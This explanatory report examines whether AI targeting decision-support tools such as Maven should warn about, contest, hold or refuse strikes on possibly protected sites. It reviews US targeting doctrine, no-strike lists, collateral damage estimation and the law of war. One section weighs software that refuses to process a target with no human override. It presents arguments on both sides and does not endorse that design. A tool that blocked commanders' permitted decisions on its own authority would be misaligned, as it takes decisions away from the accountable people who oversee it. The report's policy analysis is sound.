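# Should AI targeting tools flag or contest possible protected sites?

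## What does it mean for a targeting tool to flag or contest a site?

Targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack and which weapon to use. Software now does much of this work. It sorts satellite and drone images, marks and ranks objects that may be worth attacking, and suggests which aircraft or missile could reach them. These programs are decision support tools, which gather, rank or check information for the people who decide on strikes but do not fire weapons themselves.

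Some of the places that AI targeting tools display are protected sites, such as schools, hospitals and places of worship, which the law of war shields from attack unless they become military objectives. When the data behind a proposed strike suggest that the target is a school, the software could show a warning, require an explanation, block the strike, or do nothing. The choice drew wide attention after 28 February 2026, when a US cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that the strike killed over 170 people, most of them children, and considers it unclear whether AI played any part.

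### From nomination to strike

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes American targeting as a six-phase cycle. Other countries divide the work differently, but the steps are much the same.

A commander first sets objectives and priorities. Analysts then look for things whose loss would serve those objectives. When someone nominates a building, for example, analysts open an electronic folder and fill it with intelligence about what the building is, what it does for the enemy and exactly where it stands.

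A proposed target can then go through two checks, vetting and validation. Vetting checks that the intelligence behind the target is accurate and current. It is optional, and intelligence agencies do it at the commander's request, mainly when there is a high risk that analysts have misidentified the target or when it may have both civilian and military uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argue that vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies and divert attention from the risky ones. If the agencies raise concerns, the commander still has full authority to attack. Their reply is meant to clarify the risk, "not to reduce or share in" it. Validation checks whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders about when it may use force). A board or similar body usually decides. Targets that pass go on a target list, some with restrictions,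 such as a ban on cluster munitions. Commands also keep a no-strike list, a database of sites that forces may not attack unless someone formally changes their status.

Next, planners match weapons to the target and work out the side effects. They use collateral damage estimation, a stepwise method for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects around a target. The estimate informs the decision, but the doctrine rules out deciding by numbers alone. If the expected harm passes certain limits, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides. Otherwise the commander approves, rejects or amends the prioritized list, and units receive their orders, then plan and carry out the attack. Earlier decisions can still be questioned during execution, when staff are supposed to confirm that they still hold and may change or cancel them. The cycle ends with an assessment of what the strike did.

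That is deliberate targeting, for targets that planners know about in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets identified during current operations, usually the present 24 hours. Staff find a possible target, fix its position, track it, decide whether and how to attack it, engage it, and assess the result. Validation, the no-strike list and the damage estimate all still apply, but staff handle them in the same step as weapon selection and approval. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general rigor in both modes, but concede that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail before they strike it. Outsiders can see little of how this compressed process works because the services' detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

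For a warning, the main difference is how much time there is. A barracks will probably still be there in a few days, but a missile launcher on a truck may be gone in ten minutes.

### What the software does

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish modern decision support systems that process intelligence from those that nominate or recommend targets. The distinction is useful here because a program that labels a building in a photograph and a program that proposes bombing it can both misidentify the building, but only the second puts it forward for attack.

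The best-known American targeting tool is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a program the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The software company Palantir became the project's main industry partner after Google withdrew. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Maven puts such feeds on one map. Computer-vision models detect possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and each appears on the user's screen inside a yellow box. Without leaving the program, the user can select one, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result. Large language models, the technology behind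 chatbots, let users ask questions in ordinary English and search thousands of detections for patterns.

Maven makes targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using it matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported in March that every American regional command has the system. Allies are buying it too, and *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) describes a contract of about $300 million for five years' access.

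Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a warning tool that Palantir already sells. The tool, called Collateral Concern Check, searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar sites. The search always covers the no-strike list. The customer chooses the radius, what other data to include, and how many times staff must run the check during the targeting process. An optional AI feature looks for signs of civilians in less structured material, and users confirm or reject what it finds. Software may also be moving closer to legal judgment. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, cites reports that the Pentagon used AI in Iran to evaluate whether targeting was lawful.

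None of this makes Maven an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons as those that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" with no further human intervention, a definition reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier will attack unless something prevents it. When a decision support tool makes the same mistake, a person has to believe it and act on it before anyone is harmed.

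The person is therefore the safeguard, and that safeguard can fail in two well-known ways. One is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than the evidence warrants, including treating the lack of a warning as clearance. The other is responsibility diffusion, in which each participant feels less duty or blame because many people and machines share a decision. Blanchard and Bruun describe the decision to use force as a series of interdependent decisions by many people, and diffusion can occur in such a series. For example, the analyst may assume the lawyer will catch a mistake, while the lawyer assumes the database is current and the commander assumes that both of them checked.

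The boundary with autonomous weapons is also less firm than the definition suggests. The Patriot air defense system has a manual mode and an "auto-fire" mode, so the same machine can fall on either side. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that users can automate parts of Palantir's platform until the operator only approves the target and the system connects sensor to weapon. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, insists that humans always make the final decision to engage. Even if that is true, the human's role may be a single tap on a tablet, and the decision then depends heavily on what the tablet shows.

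### Five degrees of intervention

In a hypothetical case, a target database lists a building as a barracks, and nobody has reviewed the entry for eight years. Satellite images from last month show a playground in the yard. The building may be a school, but it may also house soldiers' families, or the army may have taken over a school and left the playground in place. A targeting officer is about to submit the building for approval as a target.

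The lowest degree is silence, where the screen lists the site only as a barracks and the officer sends it on. The officer can't tell whether the software compared the new images with the old entry and found nothing odd, had no new images, or never made the comparison. In this case there is evidence that the site may be protected, but the people who decide do so without it.

A flag is a notice that a site may be protected, and the officer using the tool can dismiss it. It might read, "Possible playground, image from last month; entry last reviewed eight years ago." The officer has to respond, but a single click is enough to close the notice, and that click goes unrecorded unless the designers have made the tool record it. Palantir's check is roughly a flag preceded by a search. The customer can require officers to run the search, but they can still reject the AI's detections.

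A tool contests a target when it disputes it and gives reasons that a person must answer. The mildest form is an objection that needs a recorded answer. The tool displays its reasons, the playground and the age of the entry, and the file goes no further until the officer writes a reply. The officer might cite drone footage from Tuesday that shows military trucks and men in uniform, or might just type "confirmed barracks". The software accepts either reply, and the officer still decides alone. But the reply is recorded with a name and a time, so the commander can read it before the strike and an investigator can read it afterwards.

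A hold pauses the strike until a named person, usually a second reviewer, releases it, so the officer can no longer clear the matter alone. An image analyst from outside the officer's team, for example, might look at the pictures and either release the target or send it back for vetting. If nobody responds to a hold, the strike stays paused, whereas a strike can go ahead when nobody responds to a flag.

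The strongest response is refusal, in which the tool does not process the target and no user or reviewer can override this within the program. In effect, the people who wrote the rule made the decision, possibly months earlier and with no knowledge of this building. Refusal does not make the building safe, because a commander who is sure that it is a barracks can plan the strike with other software, or with a map and a telephone.

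A single tool can use several of these degrees. For example, it might flag a playground and hold any target whose coordinates match an entry on the no-strike list.

### Two kinds of error

The playground may mean that the target itself is protected and the database has misclassified it. If instead the building really is a barracks and the school is across the road, the target is valid and the danger is to the school.

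These errors need different remedies. If the school is across the road from the target, planners can choose a smaller weapon, strike at night, or give up the target because the expected harm is too great. If the "barracks" is itself the school, a smaller weapon would still hit a school, so planners should find out what the building is. In the American procedure, vetting is meant to catch misclassified targets, and collateral damage estimation covers what stands nearby. An estimate based on the building being a barracks could correctly predict the harm to the houses on either side and still leave out the children inside it.

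A search by radius has a similar weakness. It will find a school across the road from the target if any of the chosen data sets lists it, but it will find that the target itself is a school only if one of those data sets is more up to date than the entry that put the building on the target list. According to the preliminary account that Klare summarizes, the school in Minab was misclassified because it had once been part of a military base and the intelligence maps did not show the change.

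### Reasons for and against

The main argument for intervention is that records go out of date and people lack the time to correct for this. Palantir's engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that software can search aid workers' reports, social media posts and phone location data that people could hardly process by hand. An objection also leaves a record, and a hold allows more time before an irreversible act. But delay can also lead to deaths. David Deptula, a retired US general who welcomes such tools, blames restrictive approval rules for a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. He also expects a war with China to involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, and thinks these tools would not suit it. Frequent false or unimportant warnings can cause alert fatigue, in which users pay less attention to later warnings.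 Users may also come to treat the absence of a warning as permission, and adding another check may make everyone else feel less responsible. A political objection to letting tools refuse is that it gives software designers a say in decisions that belong to commanders. It is also unclear whether AI protects civilians at all. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm.

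## How do armed forces screen for protected sites?

A warning from a targeting tool would add to the checks that armed forces already make. The US military has two main ones. Staff compare each target with a no-strike list and estimate how much harm a strike would do to whatever is nearby. Both checks depend on a correct record of what the target is.

### Which rules are public

A single instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, contains the rules for both checks. The public can read the 2009 and 2015 editions but not later ones. Defense Daily, a trade publication, reported in January 2021 that commands were using a classified edition C. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites edition E, dated July 2024, which only users with military or government access can open.

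The school still teaches the no-strike process, the same five levels of damage estimation and a casualty worksheet, so the structure is probably still in place. But blast tables, site categories and limits on the age of images could all have changed since 2015, and the Pentagon has confirmed one large change, the removal of casualty limits in 2018. The wider targeting doctrine is easier to track because the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2013 and 2018 editions are both public.

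### No-strike lists

Each regional US command keeps a no-strike list for the countries it has plans for, and its commander approves the list. Intelligence agencies, military units, allies, the State Department and aid organizations can nominate sites. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commands to expect information by fax, phone, e-mail or personal visit. A good nomination gives the site's name, function, coordinates and outline, and if possible how many people work there and when. Analysts supervised by the Defense Intelligence Agency then approve the nomination and look for errors, such as coordinates that point to the middle of a city or two names for the same building.

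Staff start a list by querying the military's Modernized Integrated Database, which gives every facility a function code. They pull all the records with certain codes, such as 43410 for a hospital or 49610 for a grammar or high school, and can then lay the results over the map in their battle management software. This is quick, but the query will miss a school that the database still codes as a barracks, so a check against the list will not show that the school is protected.

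The sites fall into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, includes schools, medical facilities, places of worship, museums, embassies, the property of groups such as the Red Cross, refugee camps, prisons, dams, plants that could release toxic chemicals, and facilities that support astronauts. Category II consists mostly of other civilian sites, such as housing, markets, stadiums, power and water supply, banks, and food stores. A site in either category can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes.

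Analysts can't catalog a whole country at once, so they use existing target lists to decide where to look first for protected sites. If there are no target lists, they use designated search areas, and failing that, they go by region. Among urban areas, they start with the national capital, then move to regional capitals, then cities of more than 250,000 people, then 100,000, then 20,000. A school in a small town is thus among the last sites they catalog. A command may add a site before anyone has verified it if the site seems to be at risk, which is sensible because the command can correct a mistaken entry later but can't undo a strike.

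Removing a site takes more work. Staff give its database record a second, "hostile" function code, move it from the no-strike list to a target list, and log the time and reason. Only the regional commander or a designated representative can approve the change, unless a higher authority has decided otherwise. Forces may attack without updating the lists first only when intelligence confirms military use and the strike is urgent, or when troops are taking fire from the site.

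If a site on the no-strike list shows no sign of returning to civilian use after 12 months, commands should have its record deleted, although analysts keep the site under review. The Joint Chiefs set no comparable timetable for adding a barracks that has become a school. Listing the school depends on general reviews and on somebody noticing the change and nominating the building.

A separate restricted target list covers valid military targets that forces may attack only in certain ways or with certain approvals. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of remote cell phone towers that the enemy uses but American forces also need. Each entry records the restriction, the reason for it and who can approve an attack. Commands must compare the lists whenever one changes and check every target against the latest no-strike list before attacking.

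### The five levels of damage estimation

To estimate collateral damage, an analyst first checks for civilian objects within the weapon's collateral effects radius, measured from the aimpoint or from the outline of the target. A military technical group publishes this radius for each weapon, combining the reach of the blast and fragments with the weapon's likely aiming error. If there are no civilian objects inside the radius, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, where planners accept tighter limits on the weapon to shrink the radius.

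| Level | What the analyst assumes | What a low result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The largest radius for almost any conventional weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | A precision-guided weapon, warhead not yet chosen | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | That warhead, or in some cases one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | Usually, a warhead that bursts underground or inside the target, with civilians nearby indoors | That warhead under those conditions |
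| 5 | The strike may hit civilians, and the analyst estimates how many | An attack within the casualty limit, sometimes only by day or only by night |

A "low" rating still allows some risk of injury. At the first three levels, the circle is drawn so that someone standing at its edge, in the open and in a summer uniform, has a less than 10 percent chance of a serious wound. At Level 4 the standard is less than 1 percent structural damage to nearby buildings, on the theory that people indoors die mainly when the building fails. Some targets, including all dual-use targets (those that serve both soldiers and civilians), go to Level 5 no matter how far away the neighbors are.

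The analyst needs a confirmed target, its outline, recent images, a proposed weapon and, for Level 5, a table of how many people typically occupy each kind of building. Images should be no more than 90 days old, though the commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change around the target. If the analyst has nothing recent enough, the strike can still go ahead, but the analyst must tell the commander about the extra risk.

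According to the Joint Targeting School, analysts train for five days and must score 80 percent on both a practical and a written exam. The introduction to automated tools comes after the exams and does not count toward qualification. In practice, however, analysts use software for part of the work. Central Command told Defense Daily that its programs need direct input from trained analysts to produce an estimate, so if an analyst enters the wrong building, the estimate will be for that building.

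The method also doesn't account for weapon malfunctions, passing people and cars, or secondary explosions. In March 2017 a US bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul, Iraq, set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. Planners had skipped even an informal estimate because the snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 meters and earlier observation suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the strike would have refused if he had known how many people were there.

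There is also a field version for urgent strikes. A forward observer, an air controller or the aircrew usually carries it out and passes it on by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call it "a degraded mode" that can increase the risk.

### A worked estimate

The Level 5 formula is simple:

Casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

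Suppose, using invented numbers, that planners want to bomb the building with the playground, which the database lists as a barracks. Their bomb has a Level 4 radius of 100 feet. An apartment block stands 60 feet from the aimpoint, inside that radius, so the Level 4 estimate is high and the analyst goes on to Level 5.

The block measures 100 by 40 feet and has three floors, for a total floor area of 12,000 square feet. About a quarter of it lies inside the circle, so the affected area is 3,000 square feet. The local table lists eight people per 1,000 square feet at night and three by day. The casualty factor can only be 1.0 or 0.25. For people indoors, it is 1.0 if the inner half of the circle reaches their building and 0.25 if only the outer half does, as in this case.

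- Night: 3 × 8 × 0.25 = 6 casualties
- Day: 3 × 3 × 0.25 = 2.25, which rounds up to 3

If the casualty limit is five, the estimate counts as low under the 2015 rules, with the restriction "Day attack only". If both figures had been above five, the Secretary of Defense or the President would have had to make the decision, unless they had delegated it.

### What happens when the target is misclassified

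Suppose the barracks is really a school. The estimate covers only the apartment block, so it leaves out the children. Worse, the method recommends attacking by day, when the apartments are emptier but the school is full.

If the database had correctly listed the building as a school with no military use, the process should have ended before anyone drew a circle. If soldiers had been using part of it, the analyst would have had to treat it as dual-use and, without better intelligence, count everyone in the affected part as a civilian, with a casualty factor of 1.0. A school of 10,000 square feet with 20 people per 1,000 square feet would add 200 casualties to the estimate if the whole building lay within the relevant radius. In this illustration, changing one database field would raise the estimate from 3 to 203.

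Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's method, the analyst must first check whether anyone has positively identified the target, and must stop if nobody has. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs reworded this question to make clear that identification is not mainly the damage analyst's job; the analyst only confirms that someone else has done it. According to the military's own footnote to the question, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, so the five levels deal mainly with the less common cause.

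Someone might still notice a mistake at some points in the process. At Level 1 the analyst outlines the target, describes what its parts are for, and searches the images for civilian objects that are missing from the no-strike list. Commands must assume that schools and clinics on military bases are protected unless somebody confirms otherwise, and must record each one as a separate facility. That rule is directly relevant to a place like the Minab school, which had once been part of a base, but it helps only if somebody has recognized the building as a school.

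The rule on recent images does not close this gap either, because it explicitly sets no deadline for updating the database. An analyst can follow the rule and still rely on a month-old image and an eight-year-old database record. Software could help by flagging conflicts between the two.

Vetting, the optional check by intelligence agencies, should catch the same mistake earlier. The agencies involved include the CIA, the National Security Agency and the agency that analyzes satellite images, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*. The rules are in a 230-page manual. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) described it when it became public. The manual's drafters warned that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions", and they required each target folder to contain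 a minimum of information about collateral damage before vetting.

Vetting can go out of date too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to let the agencies raise their concerns again before a strike, especially if considerable time has passed since validation. They set no fixed date after which an old approval expires. Software could easily enforce an expiry date without AI.

### Casualty thresholds and their critics

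The limit of five in the example is what the military called a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If a strike was likely to harm more civilians than this, the commander needed a higher authority's approval. The law of war sets no such number, and the legal test is whether the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

Defense Daily traces the limit to the failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in October 2001. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who then ran the drone operations cell, recalls that a military lawyer stopped the shot because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. In Gersten's account, this was meant to settle such objections quickly, so the limit began partly as a way to permit strikes.

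The number then varied widely. It was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, though it was 30 for Osama bin Laden. Later, as a senior officer in the campaign against the Islamic State, Gersten sometimes phoned General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, at night to ask for a limit of 15. He says Austin left the decision to him "100 times out of 100".

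A cut-off value worked much like a hold, because it stopped the strike until a named senior person released it. If Gersten remembers correctly, his holds were always released, which suggests that a second reviewer who trusts the first may add little. The holds could still have been useful, since he may have asked for release only when he had a good case, and an officer who has to wake a general will probably consider the request more carefully.

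The Pentagon stopped using the values in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it had found them neither effective nor useful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's September 2018 doctrine kept referral to higher authority, under criteria set for each region.

Critics objected to the limits for two reasons. David Deptula, the retired general who blames restrictive rules for Omar's escape, argues that a limit of zero was far stricter than international law requires and gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who now advises the Dutch civilian protection group PAX, objects that the estimates of deaths were unreliable. When he worked on Iraq in 2003, his team used historical census figures. He also says that American forces stopped on-the-ground investigations of strikes in 2015, so nobody compared the predicted deaths with the actual ones.

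Others wanted to keep the limits. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called them a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about how many civilian casualties are acceptable. Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that civilians fared better when the limit was lower. That is plausible, but a low limit usually comes with other restraints, and their effects are hard to separate.

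Garlasco's complaint seems the most damaging, because it applies to the whole method. A 2018 study co-written by Larry Lewis of the research organization CNA, as quoted in Defense Daily, found that nobody had ever calibrated the estimates against real outcomes. A Joint Staff study had called for this in 2010. The Pentagon replied that too many factors affect civilian casualties to isolate the effect of one tool. Lewis strongly disagreed, and said that strikes on buildings regularly caused casualties that the approval process had not anticipated. Unless the estimates are compared with real outcomes, commanders can't know whether they tend to be too high or too low.

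Even a perfectly calibrated limit would not have protected the school in the example. If the apartment block had been farther away, the estimate would have been zero, and any limit would have allowed the strike.

### NATO and France

NATO also keeps a no-strike list, and its governing council of member states designates the entries. Germany recorded a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, because some sites may be listed for policy reasons. Germany wanted it to be "crystal clear" that attacking a listed site does not always break the law. The same is true of the American list, which also protects sites to preserve relations with allies and local people. A software warning should therefore give the reason for a listing, because a commander may have the authority to override a diplomatic concern but not to attack a working hospital.

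In its reservation, Italy accepts a duty to identify the target during the execution phase only for dynamic targeting, where staff do so when they fix the target's position. For a planned target, Italy would presumably rely on the earlier identification, so an old mistake can go uncorrected.

NATO, Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands run damage estimation courses with the same material as the Joint Targeting School, and can change only the welcome brief and course administration. These allies therefore share the method, and probably its dependence on a correctly identified target. Allied analysts with better information might still catch an American mistake in identifying a target, but running the same five levels again would not reveal it.

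France's military doctrine center describes damage estimation as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework" (CICDE, 2014). The Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly say that the method should not be the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful military target. A tool that held strikes merely because the estimate was high would conflict with this rule, but it could still hold a strike when nobody had confirmed what the target was, because a lack of identification already stops the process.

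### The civilian harm program

In January 2022 Austin, by then Secretary of Defense, ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. The plan, published that August, created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and put specialists in the commands. It also addressed misidentification and called for people who would challenge the assumptions behind a target, much as an AI tool that contests targets would. According to MilitarySpot, the Pentagon later turned this effort into a formal instruction with lasting policies, responsibilities and procedures.

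While the Pentagon was still drafting the instruction, Holewinski predicted on a podcast quoted by Defense Daily that it would mostly concern investigations and payments after a strike, and said that neither amounted to "real protection". The specialists and the challenge teams went beyond those two measures, at least on paper.

Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon began to dismantle the program in 2025. It moved to close the policy office and the center, and cut the staff who worked on civilian harm. The center has some legal protection because Congress wrote it into the US Code in the defense act for 2023, and only Congress can repeal that law. A 2018 act requires a senior civilian official to oversee the department's policy on civilian casualties. Neither law makes a strike wait for the center's approval. A secretary can rewrite or cancel the instruction without a vote in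 Congress.

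## What does the law of war require when a site may be protected?

The law of war limits how armed forces fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. It has no rule about targeting software. Its duties fall on the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks. What the law requires of them determines whether a tool must look for schools and whether an officer must answer its warning.

The most detailed rules are in a treaty, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Many of its rules still bind those countries as customary law, meaning practices that states generally follow and accept as legally binding.

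### What an attacker may strike

Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires forces to tell civilian objects apart from military objectives and direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use" and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Everything else is a civilian object. Past use is not enough, so a building that housed troops ten years ago and now holds only classrooms is a civilian object. A school that soldiers have taken over as a barracks can be a military objective while they use it.

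Article 52(3) covers doubt about objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, homes and schools. If an attacker is unsure whether such an object is being used to help the enemy's military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't. Read literally, this rule is most useful when the attacker knows that a building is a school but not whether soldiers are inside. It fits less well when nobody is sure that the building is a school, as with the listed barracks that has a playground. That uncertainty falls more naturally under the duty to verify, although the attacker still needs grounds to think the building meets the two conditions.

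An attack on a valid target can also be unlawful. The principle of proportionality, set out in Article 51(5)(b), prohibits attacks when the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It protects a school across the road from a barracks, but does little for a school that planners have mistaken for a barracks.

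Under Article 58, the defending side must also avoid, as far as feasible, putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas. The school in Minab stood beside a Revolutionary Guard facility, and William Boothby (2026), a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, notes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that an inquiry may find Iran in breach of its own obligations. But under Article 51(8), such a breach does not release the attacker from taking precautions.

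### Precautions in attack

Article 57 turns these prohibitions into tasks. Its first paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. For attacks, the Protocol adds more specific duties:

- Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and has no special protection.
- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians.
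- They must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause excessive harm.
- Those carrying out an attack must cancel or suspend it if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, has special protection, or would involve excessive harm.
- Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit.

The duty to cancel an attack does not specify who must act, so it can apply to a pilot or a missile operator as well as a general. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that it understood this duty to cover only people with the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. Planners must verify a target whether or not anyone has raised a doubt, while the duty to cancel begins when a reason to cancel becomes apparent, which seems to require more than a suspicion.

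States outside the Protocol have much the same duties under customary law. In the Red Cross's study of that law, *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) lists the duty to take constant care and feasible precautions as Rule 15.

### Sites with extra protection

Some sites keep their protection longer than a school does, or lose it only after extra steps.

| Site | When an attack may become lawful | Special warning rule |
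|---|---|---|
| School or home | When it meets the two conditions for a military objective | None beyond the general duty to warn |
| Civilian hospital | When someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian function | The attacker must warn first, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the occupants must have ignored the warning |
| Major cultural or religious site | Article 53 gives no exception of its own, but the 1954 Hague Convention allows one for imperative military necessity | A 1999 protocol to that convention requires a warning whenever circumstances permit |
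| Dam or nuclear power station | When it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop this | None beyond the general duty to warn |

The restriction on dams and nuclear plants applies if an attack might release dangerous forces, such as floodwater, and cause severe civilian losses. Article 53 covers only monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of the cultural or spiritual heritage of peoples, so an ordinary village mosque gets the same protection as a school.

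Hospitals are the hardest case for software. Under Article 13, a hospital does not lose protection just because its staff carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, sentries guard it, or wounded soldiers are inside. Detecting armed men at the gate therefore does not show that the hospital is a lawful target. An attacker also cannot rely on the lack of notice from the other side, because Article 12 protects medical units whether or not anyone has reported their location. The United States has ratified the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists Article 18 of the fourth convention as also protecting civilian hospitals, and Article 19 contains a similar warning rule.

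### What "feasible" means

States generally read "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) treats a precaution as feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff, danger to the attacker's own troops, or the chance that a target escapes. This comparison applies only to precautions, so commanders cannot use it to justify disobeying the ban on attacking civilian objects.

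Under Wolf's approach, the existing error rate matters. If 20% of a method's selections are mistaken, halving that rate would spare 100 civilian objects or people in every 1,000 selections. If 1% are mistaken, halving the rate would spare five. The law might require an expensive precaution in the first case but not in the second.

### How much doubt is too much?

Lawyers disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol tells planners to call for more information even when their doubt is slight. Britain presumes civilian status only when the doubt is substantial. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, rejects any single threshold. He asks whether the attacker is "confident enough in the circumstances" to attack lawfully, as Boothby reports in the Lieber Institute's *A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023).

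The Red Cross commentary and the British position conflict less than they seem to, because the commentary is about when to look further and the British position is about when to hold fire. An officer could reasonably ask for another image because of a slight doubt, then attack if the image shows army trucks and no children. Vague wording can still cause problems. American intelligence standards allow analysts to call something "likely" at 55 percent, so a "likely barracks" could have a 45 percent chance of being something else.

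The Pentagon has changed its view on whether customary law presumes civilian status. Its Law of War Manual, first published in 2015, denied that it does. The drafters thought such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to mix military objectives with civilian ones. Leading experts called the denial a "clear error", according to the Lieber Institute's *A Welcome Change to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (2023). An article in Lawfare pointed out that an Army legal deskbook nonetheless relied on the Manual to deny that American forces have any legal duty to presume that objects are civilian.

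In July 2023 the Pentagon's general counsel, Caroline Krass, issued a revision of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual. Commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives (quoted in Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, Lieber Institute). Krass called this a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. The revision also added a section on feasible ways to verify targets. Forces may still attack "even if they have some doubt" (quoted in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack*, Lieber Institute), as long as they decide in good faith on the information available and take feasible precautions to verify the target. The Manual sets no fixed standard of proof but rules out attacks based on mere speculation.

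*DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) calls the change a well-intended mistake that could endanger both groups. Nasu and Watts object that the new presumption applies before any doubt has arisen, and so requires soldiers to see their whole environment as civilian. Boothby, in the Lieber Institute commentary, shares some of their concern about the wording but approves of the change, and considers Article 52(3) to be customary law. For schools, the Protocol and the Manual now seem to differ little in practice, because under both the attacker starts by assuming the school is protected and needs information to overcome that assumption.

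The Pentagon does not appear to have revised these passages since, but Hegseth has replaced some of the people who apply them, the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) objects to their replacement. In August 2026 the Pentagon told Congress that it had "a strong record of compliance with the law of war", a claim that Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) disputes.

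### Must a force verify the tool as well as the target?

Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage at which a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians. With AI, these stages include choosing the software as a method and choosing the features it looks for. If the duty covered only some stages, carelessness at another could undo the care taken there. In Wolf's example, a force establishes with great care that a factory is a military objective, then orders its pilots to bomb from so high that they can't distinguish it from civilian factories. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia likewise expected commanders to set up an effective intelligence system and to use available technical means to identify targets.

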